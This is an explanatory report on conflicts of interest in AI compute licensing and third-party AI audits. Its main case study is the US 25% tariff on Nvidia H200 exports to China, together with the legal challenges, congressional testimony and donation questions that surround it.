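# Conflicts of interest in AI compute licensing and third-party AI audits

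## Licences, audits and what counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest in AI governance arises when a body stands to gain from a judgement it must make impartially about who may use AI chips or models, or whether a developer's safety claims are true. A government agency can allow a chip maker to ship to one foreign buyer but not another. A company that vets customers for a regulator can clear one start-up and turn away a competitor. An outside auditor can report that a developer's safeguards work, or that they don't. Each of these decisions affects how much money companies make, and some of that money can go to whoever made the decision.

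### Compute, and why someone can withhold it

Compute is the computing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training also takes data and algorithms, but these can be copied freely, while chips have to be manufactured. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute the easiest of these inputs to control. Training an advanced model often takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. A seller or a state can physically keep chips from a buyer. Regulators can measure computing power, so they can set numerical limits in their rules. Only a few companies design the chips, fabricate them or build the machines that print their circuits, so a rule that binds those few reaches almost every developer.

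A supply that narrow gives great power to whoever controls it, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute. Sastry, the lead author, worked at OpenAI, whose training runs such controls would cover. Anyone can check the four properties against the chip market, so this affiliation doesn't invalidate the analysis. But people who know compute well enough to propose rules for it may well work for a company that would have to follow them.

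A licensor is any public or private body that decides who may obtain or use chips, cloud computing or a model, and on what terms.

### Licences in force and licences only proposed

The most important government licence today is the export licence. A company that wants to ship a controlled AI chip out of the United States needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, and in January 2026 BIS published a rule under which it decides on such sales case by case, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. Deciding case by case gives the agency a lot of discretion. According to House committee records described in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Tencent received permission for all 150,000 chips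 it had asked for, while Alibaba received permission for 75,000 out of roughly 950,000.

Private licences are ordinary contracts. A cloud company rents out its chips, for example, or a developer sells access to a model through an application programming interface, which lets the customer's software send requests and receive answers without holding the model itself. These contracts are rarely called licences, but they similarly let the seller pick its customers, set the price, forbid certain uses and cut a customer off. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up most of this control because anybody can then copy them.

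Licences for training runs exist only as proposals. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues urged the British government to make AI companies report training runs above a very high threshold, and perhaps later require a licence for them. They also wanted cloud companies to check the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks must. They argued that these rules would burden only a handful of high-risk projects. One of the five signatories worked at OpenAI. That year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took a similar position.

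*Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), argues against licensing AI. He argues that a licence primarily excludes others. The FCC, which issues US radio spectrum licences, oversees more than three million licences. By his account, broadcasters kept their exclusive rights while the public duties attached to them were weakened at the industry's request. He also argues that free, open models would let "pirate AI" flourish alongside licensed AI, much as pirate radio does alongside licensed stations.

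The practical objection is stronger against licences for models than against licences for compute, because a laptop can run or modify a small open model but can't train a frontier one. The exclusion argument is harder to answer. A very high threshold spares small firms today, but any that wants to compete at the top has to cross it, and would then need a permit that the incumbents already hold. The former chairman still wanted regulation, with a new federal agency and behavioural standards for every provider, but without the "golden ticket" for a few. Google, Meta and Microsoft all give money to Brookings, a Washington think tank, which discloses this at the foot of the article and denies that it affected the findings. It's hard to say which way the donations would have biased the article, because Microsoft had spoken up for licensing while Meta had built its strategy on open models.

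No US licence for training runs existed by late 2026. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, relies on voluntary reviews before release. It creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The order does not ban licences, however, and Congress could still legislate to require them.

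The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The House version covers systems that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and the department's secretary would revise that threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. By revising it, the secretary would decide which companies need authorisation.

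The bill was unlikely to pass when Cappelletti (2026) reported on it for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and it was still in committee in November. By then the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. But Trump still holds the White House, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the scope and timing of any new AI law as uncertain.

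### What an AI audit is

An auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer's claims, models or practices, and the developer is the auditee. People use "audit" loosely for almost any outside test of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its terms more narrowly. To verify is to confirm that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the compute it used. To evaluate is to measure or analyse the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. A frontier AI audit does both, against relevant standards and with deep access to non-public information.

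A developer might announce that its new model can't help an amateur build a weapon, and that a safety committee approved the release. An evaluator who tests only the model can probe the first claim by giving the model weapons-related tasks and scoring the answers. To check the second, an auditor has to read the committee's records, interview staff and find out whether the committee approved the version on sale. The auditor depends on documents that the developer holds.

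An audit's trustworthiness depends on how much the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so for now even a scrupulous auditor works largely from material the company chose to provide.

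Few organisations do this work. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. Most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues judge that auditing in the full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

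Several of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research or UL Solutions, organisations that test AI systems or other products and could gain if audits became routine. But the restraints they propose would also bind auditors, starting with compulsory disclosure of financial ties.

The Commerce Department could soon oversee both licensing and auditing. The Frontier Act, a House bill from summer 2026, would let a department official license the organisations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

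### Duty, interest and risk

A common definition of a conflict of interest in professional ethics has three parts: a primary duty to judge on someone else's behalf, a secondary interest such as income or a career, and a risk that the interest will unduly influence the judgment. For example, an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer owes the public an honest verdict but also wants to keep the client, which might lead it to soften the verdict. The conflict exists even if every verdict is fair, so finding a conflict doesn't show that any judgment was distorted.

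A conflict of interest, in the sense used here, requires both self-interest and a duty to be impartial. A chip maker that sells to the highest bidder has no duty to be impartial between bidders, so it has no conflict. It acquires one when it takes on a job that calls for impartial judgment, such as vetting customers under a government rule. A developer that assesses the safety of its own model has a conflict from the start. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product can ship on time.

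Bribery is an exchange, such as an exporter paying a licensing officer to approve a shipment. A conflict of interest can exist without a deal or bad intent. Bias is a skew in the judgment itself, whatever its cause. For example, an evaluator who is convinced that all advanced AI is dangerous may read an ambiguous test result as alarming, even with nothing to gain from it.

Regulatory capture is an outcome in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. An example would be an agency that exempts the largest developers from its main safety rule because they lobbied for it, when the exemption harms the public. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term only when a policy both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Capture is thus much harder to prove than a conflict of interest, which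 an outsider can often establish from a contract or a payroll.

In the older theory of capture, established firms ask for strict rules, including licences, to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and most of the experts worried about the opposite, that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Most did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. The interviews took place almost two years before the H200 decision, so they are weak evidence about how chip licensing works now. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, because companies make them when a rule threatens their business.

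### Who sets the terms, and how the terms can pay

A standard-setter writes the thresholds, tests and criteria that licensors and auditors apply. It can be a public body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI companies created to work on common safety practices.

| Actor | Terms it sets | What it could gain | Main channels |
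|---|---|---|---|
| Government licensor | Which chips may go to which buyers, in what number, on what conditions | Revenue from the sales it approves; for individual officials, a later job in the industry | Fees, continued business |
| Private licensor (chip maker, cloud company, developer selling model access) | Price, supply, permitted uses, grounds for cutting a customer off | Sales, weaker competitors, knowledge of customers' plans | Fees, exclusion of rivals, control of information |
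| Developer as auditee | Choice of auditor, access to models and records, timing, what the auditor may publish | A favourable verdict, an earlier release, silence about faults | Control of information |
| Auditor | Scope, methods and level of assurance, so far as the auditee agrees; the verdict | Payment, the next contract, access to the next model | Fees, continued business |
| Standard-setter | Thresholds, tests, pass marks | Rules that its members already meet and newcomers do not | Exclusion of rivals |

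Fees are the most visible source of conflicts of interest. A government that takes a share of each licensed sale loses money when it refuses a licence. Under the auditee-pays model, a company chooses and pays the auditor that judges it.

Excluding rivals can be worth more to a company than any fee, and it doesn't require a payment. A cloud company that also builds models may benefit when a competing developer can't rent enough chips. Established developers benefit from a safety standard that matches what they already do, especially if they helped draft it.

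The prospect of future business can create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Even an evaluator that takes no money can fear that it will lose early access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. Government institutes have some reason for the same fear, because developers take part voluntarily. Officials who issue licences can be influenced in a similar way by their career prospects. Wei and colleagues include the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, among the ways companies can shape officials' incentives.

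Control of information is the least visible of the four. Developers usually admit evaluators under ad hoc confidential contracts, and can influence what an assessment covers, when it happens and how much of it the public sees. Regulators need information too, and the companies they regulate often have the best information. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reported on a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions for the H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, received edits, and had its lawyer explain the Chinese companies' position on a call with US agencies. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the changes.

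## Government revenue from AI chip export licences

When the US government lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, it takes a 25% cut. It collects the money through an import tariff, although the chips only pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is supposed to decide whether to allow these sales based on security and foreign policy, but the government earns money from them only if BIS approves them.

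### From a ban on the H20 to a cut of H200 sales

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip than the H200, to stay within the Biden administration's export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale to China anyway, along with that of a comparable chip from AMD, a US rival. The administration reversed the decision about three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, the administration announced in July that it would approve the sales but held back the licences. On 6 August Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The Commerce Department approved the licences two days later.

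Trump said at a news conference on 11 August that he had told Huang "I want you to pay us something", asked for 20% and settled for 15%. AMD agreed to the same rate. The administration had changed its mind about the sales before it agreed on a price, so money may not explain the reversal. But Nvidia got no licences until it agreed to pay.

A 15% share of $7.1 billion in sales is about $1.1 billion. The Tax Policy Center cites a Wall Street estimate of about $2 billion in revenue from the arrangement, which implies sales of roughly $13 billion.

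In December 2025 Trump extended the revenue-sharing approach to Nvidia's H200, at a higher rate of 25%. He wrote in a post, quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*, that the payments would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred, but within eight months the administration had gone from banning the H20 to allowing sales of the much more powerful H200.

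Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has described how the two sides reached 25%, drawing on closed-door testimony that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, gave in December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reports Meeks as saying that Trump first demanded 50% of Nvidia's profits from the sales. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* reports him as saying that Huang negotiated the figure down, but describes the original demand as half the revenue. In a statement reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *Meeks Claims Trump Negotiated Nvidia Chip Sales to China Scandal* (2026), Meeks added that Teter had warned Nvidia there was no lawful way simply to hand profits to the government. Meeks said the administration then "concocted a workaround".

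Meeks is a political opponent of Trump and was summarising testimony given in private. The committee's Republicans published their own summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), which does not list the revenue share among the five. The claim that 50% was demanded therefore depends on Meeks's account, but Trump himself announced the link between licence and payment.

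### How the January 2026 mechanism works

The government set up the 25% charge through two documents in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency treats applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) is a presidential proclamation that put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Both took effect on 15 January. A licensed sale now goes through these steps:

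1. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence. The chip must fall below set limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth. Nvidia must certify, among other things, that the sale won't delay orders from US customers and that the chips are not for military use. Total exports of the product to China may not exceed half of what Nvidia has shipped to customers in the United States.
2. Nvidia brings the chips into the United States from Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures them. BIS considers applications case by case only if the chips leave from the United States. It presumes that it will refuse any application to ship them to China from elsewhere.
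3. Nvidia owes a duty of 25% of the chips' value when they enter the country. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies and several other domestic uses, but a chip on its way to China fits none of these.
4. An independent laboratory in the United States tests the shipment and certifies that the chips perform as the application described.
5. Nvidia sends the certificate to BIS and exports the chips. Companies can often reclaim the duty on goods that they import and then export again, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out.

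The test serves a purpose besides revenue, because exporting a chip more powerful than the licensed model would defeat the limits. But the laboratory may test just a sample from each batch, while the tariff applies to the whole shipment, all of which has to pass through the United States. To check only the specifications, BIS could let Nvidia fly a sample to an American laboratory and send the rest straight from Taiwan. BIS might object that the sample could differ from the chips that ship, or that it can supervise exports better from US soil. In the rule, however, BIS explains only why laboratories should be independent and gives no reason for routing the chips through the country.

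The rule requires laboratories to test the chips in the "customs territory" of the United States, which also appears to block one way of avoiding the tariff. Foreign trade zones, where companies can hold imports before paying duty, generally count as outside that territory for tariff purposes. Without this requirement, Nvidia might have had the chips tested in such a zone and re-exported them without paying the tariff.

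Outside observers read the BIS rule and the import tariff as parts of one policy. A legal analysis on JD Supra (2026) describes the rule as implementing Trump's December announcement that sales would be allowed in exchange for a 25% fee. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* concludes that the tariff is in effect a levy on exports.

The 25% tariff applies to a chip's customs value, which may be lower than Nvidia's revenue from selling it. If customs officers value a chip at a sale price of $27,000, the duty is $6,750. If they instead use the price Nvidia paid its manufacturer, for example $10,000, the duty is $2,500, or about 9% of the sale price.

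### Who may run the test

The testing laboratory is a small-scale third-party auditor, and BIS wrote conflict-of-interest terms for it. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and must not be under Chinese control. It may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or benefit from the export except through its testing fees. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and any exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until the exporter names a replacement.

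These terms address ownership but not repeat business. The exporter gives BIS the laboratory's name and finds another if BIS disqualifies it, so the exporter evidently chooses the laboratory. A laboratory that wants to test Nvidia's next shipment has some reason to avoid delaying the current one. The danger is smaller than in a safety audit because a second laboratory could measure processing speed and memory bandwidth again. BIS has also committed to routinely checking the accuracy of exporters' certifications.

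The test also can't show where the chips go after they leave the country. Meeks said Teter knew of no post-shipment checks by Nvidia on any of the H200s sent to China.

### What the government has approved and what it has collected

BIS approved far more chip sales in 2026 than took place. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*, Nvidia announced in February that it had a licence for small amounts of H200 chips, subject to the US inspection and the 25% duty. It had earned no revenue from them and didn't know whether China would let them in. Chinese customs officials had already delayed or refused some H200 shipments, according to a Financial Times report cited in Jacobs's *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*.

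Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) that by July BIS had licensed a wider group of buyers, but deliveries remained negligible. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

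ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August, as Beijing loosened its block on imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). House committee records later put Tencent's allowance at 150,000 and the total that the administration had cleared for Chinese technology companies at 272,000.

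If Nvidia shipped all 272,000 chips and paid $6,750 on each, the government would receive about $1.8 billion. That is the most those approvals could raise at an assumed price. It is unclear how much duty the government has actually collected. In November Nvidia was still leaving data-centre chip sales to China out of its forecast, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). This suggests that Nvidia didn't expect to rely on those sales, though it may still have made some.

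Deliveries in China are also an imperfect guide to payments, because the duty is due when the chips enter the United States. Nvidia could pay it and pass the test, and Beijing could still refuse the shipment. The ban on drawback would then leave Nvidia with the cost, unless it could get relief on other grounds, such as selling the chips for an exempt use in the United States.

### The incentive to approve

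The government charges $6,750 per H200, so it loses $67.5 million in revenue if it refuses an order for 10,000. The charge rises with the price, so more capable chips, which usually sell for more, bring in more revenue. These are often the chips with the strongest security case for refusal. The revenue is immediate and easy to count, but if a chip helps a foreign military, the harm may appear years later and may be impossible to trace.

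The duty goes to the federal treasury, and the proclamation reserves none of it for BIS, whose officials review the applications. Any pressure on those officials would therefore have to come from political leaders who want to announce the revenue. This differs from an agency funded by the fees it charges, but resembles the US offshore oil regulator, which once collected royalties from the drilling it regulated. The sums are also small by federal standards. The Tax Policy Center compared its $2 billion estimate with a $4.1 trillion shortfall created by the 2025 budget law.

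BIS does not seem to approve every request that would raise revenue. It turned down most of Alibaba's, for example. At the assumed price, the roughly 875,000 unapproved chips would have brought in about $5.9 billion in duty, more than three times the potential duty on all the chips cleared for Chinese companies. Alibaba may have asked for more than it expected to get, and Nvidia may not have been able to supply that many under the cap. The refusal is still evidence that considerations other than revenue limited approvals, but it can't show whether BIS would have approved fewer chips without the tariff.

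The Tax Policy Center argues that a government acting as a business partner shares in the revenue when sales go well but takes no loss when they go badly, and that it may come to favour its partner over competitors. A company could also use its political influence to get an exemption that its rivals can't. Meeks claims that the administration wrote the H200 rules for Nvidia and then presented them as rules for the whole industry. However, the rule names AMD's MI325X as an example of a qualifying chip, so AMD could apply too, even if officials had Nvidia in mind.

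House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Nvidia also donated money for a White House ballroom shortly before the administration allowed the H200 sales. The gift raises a question of influence that is separate from the tariff.

The administration defends the sales as good policy in their own right. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler said that controlled H200 sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese companies that use American chips stay dependent on American technology, and Nvidia earns money for research. The conditions on supply, buyers and performance are meant to limit the risk. If the sales are safe, there is also a reasonable case that the public should share the profit from a valuable licence.

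This defence works best if officials settle the security question before anyone discusses money. Trump tied the two together when he recalled telling Huang that he wanted payment if he was going to approve the sales. Even if the H200 decision was sound, an outsider can't easily tell how much the payment contributed to it.

### The legal case and the replies to it

In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) argues that the arrangement violates a statute and the Constitution. Dong, a former litigator, is programs director at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, an advocacy group, and wrote the article to encourage lawsuits, but she also sets out the government's likely replies.

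The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. The 15% arrangement for the H20 looks very much like such a fee, since Nvidia agreed to it in order to get its licences. The H200 tariff is harder to classify because customs officers collect it at the border under a different law, and Nvidia owes nothing to BIS for filing an application. Dong argues that this separation is only formal, because a company can't use the licence without paying the tariff.

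The government could also argue that courts should stay out of national security decisions. The 2018 act shields BIS from ordinary judicial review. Courts can still step in when an agency plainly violates a clear and specific prohibition, and Dong thinks the fee ban qualifies. In two earlier cases against BIS, the plaintiffs couldn't point to a command that specific. A court could rule on whether the charge is legal without second-guessing BIS about which chips are dangerous.

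Dong objects on constitutional grounds that only Congress may levy taxes. An agency can sometimes charge a fee that covers the cost of a service, but a charge meant to raise general revenue is a tax. For the H200, the administration relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, through which Congress lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. In the proclamation, Trump cites the Commerce Department's finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and presents the tariff as a way to encourage domestic production.

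Section 232 gives the president broad discretion, and a manufacturer that made H200s in the United States would avoid the import duty. However, the tariff exempts almost everyone who imports these chips for use in the country, so it gives American data centres no reason to buy domestic ones. It mainly applies to chips that the BIS rule requires to pass through the United States. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (White & Case, 2026) also describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States. The Commerce Department had not yet released its report when the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent wrote *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, so outsiders could not then examine the evidence behind the security finding.

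The Constitution separately prohibits any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. Dong draws on a federal appeals court's test that distinguishes a tax from a permissible fee by whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it matches the government's services. At $6,750 a chip, the duty on 100,000 chips is ten times the duty on 10,000, but BIS doesn't need to do ten times the work to review the larger application.

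The government can answer that the H200 duty is a tax on imports. Dong compares the duty with a stamp tax on marine insurance that the Supreme Court struck down for export voyages because insurance was an integral part of exporting. Bringing the chips into the United States is likewise a compulsory step in exporting them to China. A company selling the same chips to a European customer could generally ship them from Taiwan without bringing them through the United States.

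Routing the H200 through the United States lets the government tax it as an import, but also makes it easier for opponents to argue that the government is taxing an export. The H20 travelled to China from Taiwan, so the government could argue that it was never exported from a state, a question the Supreme Court hasn't squarely decided. That argument is harder to make for the H200 because it leaves from American soil.

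### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. Dong lists many companies and some states that might qualify, but they would not all want the same outcome.

| Possible plaintiff | Injury | What the plaintiff would want removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip companies already selling in China, such as Huawei | New competition from Nvidia and AMD | The licences |
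| Cloud companies that serve Chinese customers from abroad | Customers who buy chips instead of renting | The licences |
| AI developers outside China | Chinese rivals with more compute | The licences |
| Other buyers of Nvidia's chips | Higher prices or longer waits | The licences |
| Nvidia, AMD and their Chinese customers | The cost of the charge | The charge |
| States that tax Nvidia's income | Lower taxable profits | The charge |

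Plaintiffs who object to the licences must show that the government granted the licences because of the payments. Trump's remarks help these plaintiffs, but the government could reply that it would have approved the sales anyway. Nvidia, its customers and the states have a simpler task, since the charge itself costs them money. A state would still need to show that Nvidia absorbed some of the duty, and Nvidia has acknowledged that it may not be able to pass on all of the H20 charge to buyers.

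A company with standing may still not want to sue. Nvidia would be challenging a deal that opened a market to it, and would risk antagonising the agency that decides on its next application. Dong expects the Chinese buyers to pay rather than sue. Cloud companies and AI developers depend on Nvidia for scarce chips. States have less to lose commercially, so they may be the most realistic plaintiffs. In January 2026, Dong was still calling for someone to bring a case.

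### Enforcing the fee ban, limiting fees and involving Congress

Enforcing the existing fee ban would be the most direct safeguard. If a court held that the ban covers charges collected elsewhere as a condition of using a licence, the government couldn't restore the revenue share by changing where it is collected again. Such a ruling might leave the licences in place, in which case BIS would still have to decide whether the sales were wise, but without revenue at stake.

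A fee limited to costs would also remove most of the incentive, as long as BIS charged it for every application, including those it refused. BIS can't charge this fee under current law, so Congress would first have to amend the 2018 act. The fee would raise little money, since BIS expected the January rule to bring only about 100 extra applications a year.

Requiring Congress to approve any revenue share would make lawmakers publicly accountable for it. It would also address the objection that the president can't levy taxes alone. But approval would not remove the financial incentive, and it could not cure a breach of the ban on export taxes, which binds Congress as well as the president.

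BIS could separate the performance test from the import duty without waiting for a court or Congress. It could let an approved American laboratory test the chips in Taiwan and review direct shipments case by case. The duty would not apply because the chips would no longer enter the United States. BIS would lose the chance to inspect shipments there, so it would have to show that these inspections matter enough to justify routing the chips through the country.

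Congress has so far focused on the exports themselves. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had successfully lobbied against chip-export restrictions in the previous year's defence bill, and that she and others were trying again to pass them (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Members of both parties have also proposed giving Congress a larger role in chip-export decisions (Seattle Chinese Times, *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Blocking the sales would also end the government's revenue from them, but if Congress only capped the number of chips, the government would still earn money on every one sold.

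## Influence over who gets a chip licence and on what conditions

Even without the 25% charge, chip licensing could create conflicts of interest, because BIS has wide discretion over each application. When an agency applies a fixed rule, such as a limit on processing speed, a company can check whether its chip qualifies and gains little by courting officials. Under case-by-case review, two similar applications can get different answers, so a company has good reason to befriend the officials who decide, help them draft the conditions, or give money to something their boss cares about.

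Outsiders can rarely check whether any of this worked. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications confidential unless the government finds that releasing them is in the national interest, although congressional committees can ask to see them. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the Commerce Department had cleared almost 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers in the six months to the end of May, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The public learned this about six months after the last of those approvals. The figure is a broader count than the 272,000 chips cleared for China's technology giants.

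BIS also depends on applicants for information. Nvidia knows its customers and supply chain far better than a licensing officer does, so the officer may struggle to tell whether a proposed condition is unworkable or just inconvenient. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House investigators that he was not familiar with the military uses of his company's technology and would defer to the government on them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). If BIS and Nvidia each rely on the other for the knowledge they lack, it's possible that nobody checks whether a particular buyer is dangerous.

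### Chinese buyers' edits to the draft conditions

Two House committees questioned Huang on 1 December 2026 and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, the next day, both under oath and behind closed doors. Most of what the public knows about these interviews comes from the members of Congress who asked the questions.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans give the fullest account of how Chinese companies came to edit the draft conditions for H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter the draft and later asked him to present the companies' position on a call with several US agencies. Alibaba and ByteDance supplied edits, and Tencent and Baidu may have done so too. The Chinese companies wanted Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. When members asked about reports that the intermediaries might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing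 diversion within China mattered.

The January rule requires Nvidia to certify that the chips are not for military use, but a chip can move from an approved Chinese company to a military laboratory without crossing a border. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges are backed by the Chinese military.

The Commerce Department replied, in a statement quoted by Khaleej Times, that engaging directly with licence applicants about proposed conditions is "longstanding practice" and that the result was a "lengthy and robust set of licence conditions" that protected national security. Consultation can be useful, because an exporter can point out a condition that no customer could meet, and customers who must comply may know best what is practical. But the department's reply covers only applicants. Nvidia was the applicant, while Alibaba and ByteDance were among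 the buyers the conditions were supposed to restrain.

The summary is a political document, but members of the president's party wrote it, and they had little to gain by embarrassing his Commerce Department. The department did not dispute the account. It's still unclear whether any of the edits ended up in a licence.

### The $25 million donation

Nvidia pledged $25 million to the White House ballroom in October 2025 and asked to remain anonymous, according to records obtained by a newspaper and reported in IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026). The money went through the Trust for the National Mall, a non-profit that raised private funds for the project. Nvidia already had its H20 licences when it made the pledge, but Trump did not announce the H200 policy until 8 December.

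The claim that the administration asked for the money comes from Huang's private testimony, mainly as Gregory Meeks relayed it. Meeks said in a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats that "the administration" had solicited the donation. He also told reporters that Huang had named Trump personally, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's Huang said Trump solicited donation for ballroom*. The Republican summary of the same interview doesn't mention the donation, but the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said that Huang had called it an "honor".

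Huang then testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He had declined to appear at a public hearing in June, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). He confirmed the $25 million but said it was for "the United States' ballroom", not Trump's, according to Scripps News' *'You sold out your country'*. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked about a dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago that reportedly cost $1 million a head. Huang denied paying for it but said he believed Nvidia had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

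No public evidence shows that the government exchanged an export decision for the donation, and Nvidia says its support for the trust was independent of its business interests. Ordinary lobbying could also explain the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met Trump privately five days before the H200 announcement, while Nvidia wanted permission for limited sales to China.

But a company can find such a gift worthwhile without being promised anything in return. At $27,000 a chip, $25 million is the revenue from fewer than 1,000 H200s, so even a small improvement in the odds of approval could justify it. If the White House did ask, Nvidia may also have felt unable to refuse, because it needs the government's permission to sell these chips.

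### Nvidia's questions about an open investigation

Teter also contacted BIS about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities had been investigating the company since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling some of the chips to China. Alice Huang, then a senior executive at Megaspeed, had a relationship with Jensen Huang. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing.

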